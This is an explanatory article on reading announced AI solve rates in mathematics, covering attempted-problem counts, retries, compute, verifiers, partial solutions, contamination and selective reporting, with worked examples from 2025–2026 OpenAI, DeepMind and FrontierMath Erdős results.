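# How to read a claimed AI solve rate in mathematics: problems attempted, retries, compute and disclosure

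## What an announced solve rate is made of

A solve rate is the number of problems an AI system solved divided by the number it attempted, under stated conditions. Since 2025 AI developers have announced mathematical results such as percentages on a fixed test, contest scores, counts of solved research problems and single proofs, but few of these announcements contain everything a solve rate needs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, the work of an internal model that the public could not use. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) compare the 372 with the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to the model, and report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. A reader can therefore take the release as 372 advances, as a solve rate of about 9%, or as a solve rate of about 6% if only full solutions count.

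Some readers of an announced solve rate want to know whether the system really proved a particular theorem, while others want to know how reliably it produces proofs, which is what matters to anyone about to give it a new problem.

A system's failed attempts do not affect whether a theorem has been proved, as long as the check on the proof is sound. The strictest check in wide use is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A proof written in such a language is called a formal proof, and a computer checks it step by step and rejects it if any step does not follow. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Lean surely has bugs, but Epoch AI, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), expects wrong proofs to slip through exceedingly rarely. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that OpenAI's model GPT-6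 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a question about graphs from 1962, in one of three attempts. Although the two failures do not weaken that result, they matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to pay for a run on a different conjecture.

If the check can err, the number of failed attempts also affects how likely an accepted proof is to be correct. Suppose a referee, human or machine, wrongly passes one bad proof in a hundred. A system that submits 1,000 bad proofs will get about ten of them accepted, and a reader who sees only the accepted proofs cannot tell which ones are bad.

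### The parts of a rate

The formula is short:

solve rate = problems solved ÷ problems attempted

The denominator of a solve rate is the size of the attempted set, which is every problem the system received, including the ones it failed. An attempt is one run of the system on one problem, from the first prompt to a final answer or the end of the budget. Language models do not produce the same output every time, so a system may fail a problem on the first attempt and solve it on the fourth. Researchers therefore use pass@1 for the chance that a single attempt solves a problem and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts does, both averaged over the attempted set. The same model could have a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 60% on the same problems.

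The budget is the limit on money, tokens or time for an attempt. A token is a unit of text, about a short word or part of one, that developers use to count and price model output. The budget limits inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem rather than during training.

The verifier is whatever decides if an answer is right. It can be a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests a proposed number or construction, another model, or a panel of mathematicians. The verifier determines how many problems count as solved, so a lenient one raises the solve rate even if the system hasn't changed.

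The remaining components are the prompt, which is the instructions the model receives, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, instructions, memory and repeated turns. Small choices in either can have large effects. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price spent December 2025 giving batches of unsolved problems to GPT-5.2. They found that the model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. An honest prompt would presumably have produced a lower solve rate with the same model and problems.

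FrontierMath Erdős reports every part of its solve rate. The best of five models solved 2 of 68 problems, or 3%, with one attempt at each problem and at most $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The test used a Lean-based checker and a published harness, with no human guidance. Most published figures lack some of these details. It helps to look for the gaps in a fixed order, starting with how many problems the developer tried and which answers it counted as solved, then allowing for repeated attempts, working out the compute used per solution, and finding out what the prompts and the people contributed. An outsider can test all of these at once by trying to repeat the result, but only if the developer has reported them.

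### Four kinds of claim

Many of the claims from 2025 and 2026 concern Erdős problems, questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester and co-author of FrontierMath Erdős, began cataloguing them in 2023 at erdosproblems.com. By September 2026 the site held 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. AI companies took to the site because it gathered questions that had been scattered across more than a thousand papers. The problems vary widely in difficulty and importance. Epoch AI points out that many never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort once someone tried, while others have become central to whole subfields. A reader can therefore learn very little from a claim to have solved an Erdős problem without knowing which one it was.

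A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed list of problems that a model solves, with different models tested under the same rules. It is usually the best documented kind of claim, since the list and the verifier exist before any model runs and the organisers report failures as well as successes. The number of attempts, the budget and the harness are less standardised, so even two scores on the same list may not be comparable. A score of 100% is not always attainable, because some benchmarks of open problems ask for a concrete object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial, and nobody knows in advance whether the object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the organisers of one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimate that between 10% and 40% of its 50 problems have no solution of the required kind.

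AI contest results use the conditions of a competition for people. In 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and scored 35 of 42 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet or external tools, and that three former Olympiad winners graded its answers. The attempted set, the time limit and the verifier are therefore all public. But the contest rules were written for people and do not cover compute. A developer can run many copies of a model in parallel for four and a half hours and submit the best answer, and a score of five out of six does not show whether this happened. With only six problems, solving one more or one fewer changes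 the rate by 17 percentage points.

The claim that attracts the most attention is usually the solution of a single open problem. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof's correctness was never much in doubt, since nine mathematicians discussed it in a companion paper, but it was much harder to judge the model's general ability from the result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying it tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". The phrase does not give the size of the collection, which is the denominator of the solve rate, so one success could mean a rate of one in five or one in five hundred.

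Some developers start from a list of open problems and report on all of it. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open. The team solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. That is a rate of 0.6%, or 1.9% if the rediscovered solutions count. In May another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 problems, about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Readers can learn more about the systems from these low rates than from many of the grander announcements.

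Other developers publish only the successes. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from its Astra model. The programmer Simon Willison remarked the same day that there was no word on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them (Willison 2026). Ten successes from 20 problems would be a rate of 50%, and ten from 1,000 would be 1%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart by checking the ten proofs.

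### What the announcements leave out

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed this problem in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. The lecture is on video (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026), and Tao turned it into an essay the following month, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). The essay frames the question of what AI can do as a deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of correctness. Each "some" is a blank, and two people who argue over whether AI "can do research mathematics" may have filled in the blanks differently. The blanks correspond closely to the parts of a solve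 rate.

Tao complains that most of the evidence was not gathered "under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom sort the problems his essay lists into four shortcomings (reporting bias, costs, human scaffolding and contamination) and add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models. They leave out one problem Tao mentions, the non-scientific incentives behind many announcements, perhaps because no test protocol could remove them.

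Reporting bias is the distortion that results when developers announce successes but not failures. It hides the number of problems attempted, which is the denominator of the solve rate, as with the August selection. Readers also need to know how many tries the system made and how much compute it used. Otherwise, they cannot tell a system that usually solves such problems from one that did so once after a long search that used a lot of compute.

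Human scaffolding is the help that people give the model along the way. The users behind the best-known results are often strong mathematicians, and a well-chosen hint about which technique to try can be most of the solution. The natural evidence of this help would be the prompts and the reasoning trace (the model's own record of its work on a problem), but companies have mostly kept both private. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, part of its October release, promises statistics on the problems attempted, an estimate of compute, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. That is a real improvement on August, but whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out, possibly including the false starts and the hints.

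Contamination is the presence of a problem's solution, or much of it, in the material a model trained on or could look up. It is the hardest of the five to determine. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Erdős Problem 333, believing it was the first such problem a language model had resolved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 copied the old argument. But problems are sometimes listed as open only because nobody has found the paper that solves them, so a solve rate on such a list partly measures how well the list was researched.

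Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from a model reproducing a published solution to a model recombining known techniques, which is ordinary, legitimate research. Experts can disagree about where a given proof falls. Several told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results drew on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and OpenAI softened its original statement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The proofs may still be correct, but their use of earlier work affects how much credit a reader should give the model.

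The fifth shortcoming arises because each developer tests its own model on problems it chose itself. When a company announces a proof, nobody learns whether a rival's model, or the company's own model from six months earlier, could have found it too, and claims about the speed of progress depend on that comparison.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a benchmark under controlled conditions fixes every shortcoming except contamination, and that using open problems fixes that too, since no complete solution exists for a model to reproduce. This seems right, at least until solutions appear and enter the training data of later models. But their models must write the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's standard library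 did not yet contain. A low score on such a test may therefore understate what a model can prove in ordinary prose.

The evidence Tao singles out comes from the First Proof project and does not use Lean. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online, and expert referees grade the answers. In the second batch, four AI systems were tested on ten problems, and at least one system's answer passed on seven of them. That 70% is the combined rate for all four systems, and any single system may have solved fewer.

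## Counting the problems that were attempted

Headlines rarely give the number of problems a developer tried, but a reader can often find it or at least put limits on it. Sometimes it appears later in the announcement or in the accompanying files. If the problems came from a public catalogue, the size of the catalogue is an upper limit. Employees also mention failures in interviews and on social media. If none of this helps, phrases in the announcement such as "a selection of" or "a few other" usually still show that something is missing.

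### The October 2026 release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a good one to practise on, because the company did give a denominator. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) has three counts: 722 manuscripts, 372 sets of related results, and approximately 4,000 research problems that the model attempted during testing. A solve rate needs the 372 and the 4,000:

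372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%

Rounding the count to 4,000 hardly affects the rate. If the true number was between 3,800 and 4,200, the rate was between 8.9% and 9.8%. Chance also has little effect with so many problems. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary from one sample of this size to another, is about half a percentage point.

The solve rate depends much more on what counts as a success. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the 372 as results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on open problems", so the count includes partial results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. A special case settles a question for only some of the objects it covers. The remaining 10% or so, about 37 results, are neither. They also found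 that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

| What counts as a success | Number | Rate, out of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 372 results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions and special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
| Full solutions only | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

A Lean proof can certify a partial result as well as a full solution, so the 156 results with Lean proofs are not necessarily among the 234 full solutions. The two groups add up to 390, which is 18 more than the total of 372 results, so at least 18 results must belong to both groups, and at most 156 can. The model therefore fully solved between 0.5% and 3.9% of the 4,000 problems with a complete Lean proof. Narrowing that range would require going through the results one by one.

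The figure for Lean proofs also depends on the date. OpenAI said it would add formal proofs to its repository as it obtained them, so the 3.9% could rise without the model solving anything new. The other rates can fall if OpenAI withdraws proofs, and it had already withdrawn three by 10 October.

Many people will know the release by its largest number, which is in the title of TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dividing 722 by the 4,000 problems gives 18%, almost twice the proper rate, because it counts papers instead of sets. A set can contain a main finding, papers with supporting arguments and alternative proofs of the same theorem, and the 372 sets average 1.9 papers each. By this method, a model that attempted one problem and proved it in four separate papers would have a solve rate of 400%.

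Papers in the release also depend on each other. One concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If either is wrong, the proof fails too, so the three papers are not independent successes.

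Interpreting a solve rate also means assuming that the system worked on all the problems under the same conditions. That seems nearly true here. According to Slashdot, OpenAI says a single AI agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. One exception is the best-known result, the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a large advance on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, but the release did not settle the hypothesis. OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce the proof, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more computation. Leaving the proof out would change the 9.3% by only 0.025 percentage points, but it should not be counted in an estimate of how often the standard procedure produces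 results of that importance.

Leech and colleagues also report that the apparent proofs include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18% of the list, but 18% is the solve rate only if OpenAI posed all 500 problems to its model. If it posed 300 of them, the rate is 30%.

Leech and colleagues also compare the October rate with a 45% rate they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. Their summary links the figure to a post on X by the mathematician Elliot Glazer and gives no denominator, so the 45% is best treated as their report. It could be 5 problems out of 11, rounded to a whole number, or 1,800 out of 4,000. A fall from 45% to 9% could mean that OpenAI moved from a short list of promising problems to a long list of mixed ones, or began to count differently. It would be evidence of a weaker model only if both figures came from similar problems.

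### When only the successes appear

Tao had already quantified reporting bias in a post in January, before his July 2026 lecture. He pointed to a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded AI systems' results on Erdős problems, including the failures. The success rates at the time were 1 to 2%. About 700 Erdős problems were then open, so a system with that rate would solve between 7 and 14 of them if someone ran it on them all. Somebody who followed only the announcements would see a new solution every week or two for months, and could easily conclude that the system solved most of the problems it attempted.

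The January figures are out of date. DeepMind's run in May had a solve rate of 2.5% and OpenAI's in October had 9.3%, both with newer models. These rates can't be read as a trend, because the January, May and October systems worked on different lists of problems. Some of the rise must come from better models, because by October AI had solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. How much comes from the choice of problems is unknown.

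Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions in general as a numerator without a denominator. The description fits OpenAI's ten advances of August 2026, because the number of problems attempted is unknown. Willison asked about the failures on the day of the announcement. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave part of an answer when he said that the company had tried other major problems without success, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Brown gave no number, so his remark establishes only that the solve rate was below 100%.

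On 2 September a mathematician posting on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, and worked out a success rate of about 2%. That rate is plausible and close to what Ivanisvili and Seven had recorded in January, but it is based on hearsay and not fit to cite as the solve rate.

Even a confirmed count of 500 attempted problems would not establish the solve rate, because the number solved is uncertain too. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and restricted it to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out because they were more recent or less interesting. If it solved 25 of the 500 and OpenAI announced the best ten, the solve rate was 5%, but dividing ten by 500 gives 2%. Dividing the number announced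 by the number attempted therefore gives only a minimum for the solve rate, provided that the announced proofs are correct.

The September 2026 announcement of the Navier–Stokes result gives a vaguer count of the problems attempted. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations that describe the motion of fluids can break down, and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort to test an internal model on all the open Millennium problems "and a few other high-impact problems". The company also gave the system a set of easier problems, and the system first solved one of these, a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, which they solved about 88 hours after the start.

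Six Millennium problems were open when the effort began, so on those alone the solve rate was one in six, or 17%. The five failures are hard to interpret because OpenAI stopped work on them early when another problem looked more promising, and nobody knows what the agents would have done with the full 88 hours and the extra help. Leaving the five out would be worse, since the rate would become 100%. The attempted set should include every problem the system received, even those the developer gave up on early, and the developer should say when and why it stopped. Otherwise a company could briefly try a thousand problems, continue with the twenty that looked promising, solve ten, and report a rate of 50%.

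When a developer doesn't say how many problems were attempted, a reader can sometimes still work out limits on the solve rate. If the unspecified collection of Erdős problems behind the unit distance result came from Bloom's catalogue, it held at most about 700 open problems, so one success means a rate of at least 0.14%. The rate could be as high as 100% if the collection held only that one problem.

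### How the choice of problems moves the rate

Two honest and complete solve rates can differ by a factor of ten because they cover different problems. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems. It solves 30% of the 100 that hardly anyone has worked on and 1% of the 900 that specialists have worked hard on. That is 30 + 9 = 39 problems, or 3.9% of the list. For the same system, a developer who tried only the neglected problems would report 30%, and one who tried only the well-studied problems would report 1%.

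Erdős problems come close to this example, and their unevenness is one reason Bloom has criticised using his own catalogue as a benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, he and Adamczewski write that AI solved many of the obscure problems by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

They name three clear exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine calls its solution the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and reports that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. On the benchmark's website, Epoch AI gives Bloom's estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August 2026. Someone interested in AI's effect on mathematics might reasonably care more about those few than about many minor successes, but each adds one to the numerator, the same as a forgotten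 exercise.

Some teams use an outside criterion to select problems. In DeepMind's May run, Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted all 353 Erdős problems that contributors to the open-source library Formal Conjectures had by then stated in Lean. This protects against cherry-picking problems the team expects to solve. But it introduces a different bias, because people can formalise a problem only if the definitions it needs are already in Lean's library or are short enough to add. Such lists presumably favour problems that are simple to state.

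Another difficulty is that the 353 are statements rather than problems. One problem can give rise to several statements, covering its separate parts and stronger or weaker variants from the commentary around it. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements the agent resolved came from seven problems, of which it had unambiguously resolved four. Of the other three, it had settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of another, and the verdict on the last depended on how one reads the word "density".

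The rate per statement is therefore 9 ÷ 353 = 2.5%. The rate per problem is 4 divided by the number of distinct problems behind the 353 statements, which must be smaller than 353. If there were 250 distinct problems, for example, the rate would be 1.6%. Dividing 4 by 353 would repeat the mistake of dividing 722 papers by 4,000 problems.

The need for an automatic check also limits which problems a benchmark can include. HorizonMath (101 problems) and FrontierMath: Open Problems include only problems whose solution is an object that a program can check. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement and cannot be put in this form, so a good score on either benchmark is little evidence of how a system would do on them. OEIS Open uses 492 conjectures that software translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the conjectures'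 mathematical significance as uncertain.

Every problem in First Proof has a short solution that its contributor has already found, whereas an open problem may be beyond all present methods. This must account for part of the difference between the seven successes out of ten in First Proof's second batch and the two out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős, although the two projects also tested different systems and used different kinds of verifier.

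### Fixing the list in advance

The usual remedy for reporting bias is to publish the list of problems before any system tries them and then report the outcome for every problem. FrontierMath Erdős does this. In August 2026 Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site and picked those he thought most difficult and interesting. He required that a human solution to each, positive or negative, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He set no target for the number of problems and no upper limit on difficulty.

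The resulting list has 68 conjectures covering 65 numbered problems. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that the choice is personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum) because both Erdős and Bloom are fond of them. A single new insight might conceivably settle all seven, though Adamczewski and Bloom would be surprised if it did.

Three of the benchmark's conjectures are certain to be linked. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. A model that proved one of them could immediately disprove the other two. It would gain 4.4 percentage points from one discovery, more than the best model's score in the first evaluation.

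Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures:

| Model | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that their points can nearly be divided into two groups with no connections inside either group. It also proved a conjecture about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. In the same run it disproved a third conjecture, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. An announcement of successes would have led with that disproof, but it cost more than the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted it as a failure under rules fixed beforehand,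 which kept the solve rate at 3% rather than 4.4%.

With only 68 conjectures on the list, chance can noticeably affect a model's score. If the conjectures are treated as a sample of problems of this kind, a standard 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's solve rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. A score of zero does not rule out a small ability to solve such problems, because a model that solves 4% of them on average has about a 6% chance of solving none of the 68.

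The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than any one of the others is also weaker than the table suggests. If it and Claude Fable 5.1 were equally good and solved two problems between them, GPT-6 Astra would solve both about one time in four. The evidence is stronger when GPT-6 Astra is compared with all four rivals together, and stronger still because it solved the same two conjectures every time Epoch AI repeated them.

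The 3% presumably understates how well GPT-6 Astra would do on Erdős problems in general, because Bloom chose what he judged to be roughly the hardest tenth of the open ones and left out the other 587. It also isn't comparable to the 9.3% from OpenAI's October release, since a different model produced those results and the lists of problems have different origins.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's benchmark website. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 25% shows how quickly a list of unsolved problems can shrink, but it is not a solve rate for any system. It combines Epoch AI's scored runs, its additional attempts with larger budgets, and everybody else's work, and nobody knows how many attempts the outsiders made. It is still an upper limit on the solve rate of OpenAI's internal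 model at that date, assuming that OpenAI gave the model all 68 conjectures and released every solution.

Published solutions cause a problem for later tests because new models may learn them in training. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all the solutions came after that. For newer models, the plan is to remove every conjecture solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Removing the 17 solved by the end of October would reduce the denominator from 68 to 51.

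The remaining 51 would probably be harder on average, since no system has solved them yet. The two problems GPT-6 Astra solved would be among those removed, so its score would fall from 3% to zero even though the model had not changed. Scores from a shrinking list are therefore comparable only if they cover the same remaining problems. The same applies when organisers remove faulty problems. In July 2026, the organisers of FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two whose checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

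Even when the list of problems is fixed, a solve rate can depend on retries and human selection. OpenAI tried all ten problems in the first round of First Proof, so the denominator was clear. But OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts to submit, and calls the process "not as clean as we would like". In the second round, the organisers ran the four AI systems themselves.

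It also matters who runs the test. The conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are public, so any developer can test its models on them privately and publish only the good scores. This would reintroduce reporting bias, through unreported models instead of unreported problems. An outside organisation can avoid this by testing each model and publishing every result, as long as developers cannot decide which results it may publish.

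### When one success is enough

Developers and their defenders can reasonably reply that if the claim is that an AI system can do something at all, one sound example proves it and failures elsewhere are irrelevant. People accept a mathematician's theorem without asking for a list of failed projects.

The reply is correct for claims about what is possible. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that an AI system can solve a Millennium Prize problem, and it would still show this if the agents had failed on a thousand others. Adamczewski and Bloom draw a conclusion of this kind from their test: that a current AI system can resolve open problems of genuine mathematical interest on its own. Two successes out of 6,800 would have supported that conclusion as well as their two out of 68 did.

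Such examples can also be an early sign of what will soon be common. Something a model manages once in several hundred tries may become routine a few models later, and a person who waited for a respectable solve rate would notice the change late. The rise from 1–2% in January 2026 to 9.3% in October somewhat supports this argument, even though the problems were different.

The reply holds only if luck could not have produced the success. A system that answered "true" or "false" at random to 100 conjectures would be right about 50 times, and its developer could announce 50 correct answers even though the system had no ability. For answers like these, readers need to know how many problems were attempted even to judge a claim that the system can solve such problems at all. A long proof that passes a sound check is different, because random guessing will practically never produce one.

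The reply does not help anyone who has to predict how a system will perform on a new problem, because estimating the chance of success and the likely cost requires counting the failures too.

It also fails for comparisons between models. In the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI describes its internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and says the release is meant to report on the progress of its models. The proof makes the claim easy to believe, but to measure the difference, OpenAI would have had to give GPT‑6 Astra the same problems with the same number of agents and the same time, and the announcement includes no such test.

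## Deciding which answers count as solved

Even when a developer lists every problem it attempted, the solve rate depends on which answers count as solutions. Google DeepMind published its counts at each stage of checking for its December 2025 run through the open Erdős problems. The solve rate ranged from 30% by the loosest standard to well under 1% by the strictest.

### From 700 problems to four new solutions

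In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave the 700 problems to Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia's own verifier reads a proposed solution written in ordinary mathematical prose and passes or rejects it. The team had too few experts to read all 700 answers, so it relied on the verifier, which passed 212 and discarded the other 488.

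A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27 for the team's specialists to study closely. The team eventually gave 200 answers a definite grade and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended.

| Standard | Answers | Share of the 700 problems | Share of the 200 graded answers |
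|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's own verifier passed it | 212 | 30.3% | – |
| People gave it a definite grade | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| New, as far as the team could find | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| New and complete | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and that version was often trivial. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. Of the four new solutions, two each settle only one of several questions in a problem, and one follows immediately from published results. That leaves Problem 1051, which the team tentatively calls "slightly non-trivial". If only that problem counts as solved, the solve rate is 1 in 700, or 0.14%.

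Readers interested in new mathematics need the 0.6% rate, while those planning to use such a system need the 31.5% rate. About two out of three answers that pass the verifier are wrong, and a person will have to find out which. Aletheia wrote at least 63 technically correct answers, and possibly more, because the verifier may have rejected some correct ones among the 488 that nobody graded.

The 9.3% from OpenAI's October 2026 release includes partial results, so it isn't comparable to Aletheia's 0.6%. The closest match for Aletheia's two new and complete solutions (0.3%) is the 5.9% of problems that OpenAI says its model fully solved. That 5.9% is an upper limit, since some of those solutions may turn out to be old or to answer the wrong question.

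### Partial solutions and special cases

Developers often count a problem as "solved" when the answer only partly settles the question, although most people take the word to mean that the question is closed. In the October release, counting special cases as solved is enough to raise the solve rate from 5.9% to 8.4%.

Benchmarks that give no partial credit still face some of this difficulty, because their organisers have to decide what counts as one problem. Three of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, lists a result that five colours are not enough. A proof of this in Lean would disprove the conjecture that the answer is 5 and earn full credit for one of the benchmark's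 68 tasks. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem would remain open, because the answer could still be 6 or 7, so the proof would add to the number of conjectures resolved but not to the number of Erdős problems solved.

Resolving a variant can also settle the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from DeepMind's run of May 2026, in which the agent settled Problem 26 by disproving a weaker version of the conjecture. The original conjecture implies the weaker one, so disproving the weaker one disproves both. The agent also resolved a variant of Problem 138, but that left the main question open. A reader can usually tell these cases apart by asking whether specialists would still describe the original question as open.

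### Solutions already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) recounts that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Finding them was useful, but none of the ten was new. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, mocked the claim, and Weil took the post down.

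The word "open" makes it easy to mistake a published solution for a new one. On Bloom's site, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one, according to a description that Feng and colleagues quote. A model may simply recall a solution that the mathematician missed, or find it with a search tool.

Feng and colleagues separate two kinds of result that a single count of "solved" problems would combine. Of the nine problems that already had solutions, Aletheia itself identified an existing solution for five. For the other four, it produced a correct argument, and people later found an earlier solution. The team checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not taken these four arguments directly from the published solutions. It may still have absorbed those solutions in training, a danger the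 team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

One of the four, Problem 397, turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Another, Problem 1089, was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known they were answering Erdős. Feng and colleagues think such duplication is common in AI work on Erdős problems because many of the solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them.

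Counts of new solutions therefore tend to shrink. Aletheia's count fell from nine, which would have been a rate of 1.3%, to four. It dropped during the team's final checks, and again as outside experts and then the public saw the results. Every reduction came from questions about the literature, not mathematical errors. The number of new solutions announced on the day of a release is best treated as a maximum.

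A proof that combines published ideas in a new way is harder to classify. One of the August 2026 results from OpenAI's Astra model concerns whether every group can be approximated by finite groups in a particular sense, a property called soficity. Scientific American reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". No earlier paper contained the solution, so the problem still belongs in the numerator.

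### Statements with an unintended meaning

A small slip in the wording of a problem can make it trivial. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, and that the same is true for every higher power. Without the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system that pointed this out would have correctly disproved the statement it was given but contributed nothing to number theory.

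Most of Aletheia's 50 misdirected answers came from ambiguous notation or definitions. Aletheia did not have the conventions of Bloom's site, so it often used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term. Other problems were missing a condition because of copying errors. For Problem 75, the site had accurately copied a non-trivial problem from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia solved it correctly, but outside experts then explained that Erdős himself had worded it wrongly in the paper.

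Sometimes nobody can say for certain which meaning was intended. Part of Problem 741 depends on the density of sets of whole numbers. A set's density is the value that the share of numbers from 1 to N belonging to it approaches as N grows. The even numbers, for example, have density 1/2. For some sets, the share doesn't approach a single value. The share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 is 1/9 up to 999 and about 5/9 up to 1,999, and it keeps moving back and forth between those two values as N grows. This set has no exact density, but it has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9.

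DeepMind's agent disproved this part of Problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the question is still open for lower density. Lean would correctly accept both proofs. Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved, though a stricter scorer could reasonably wait for the lower-density case.

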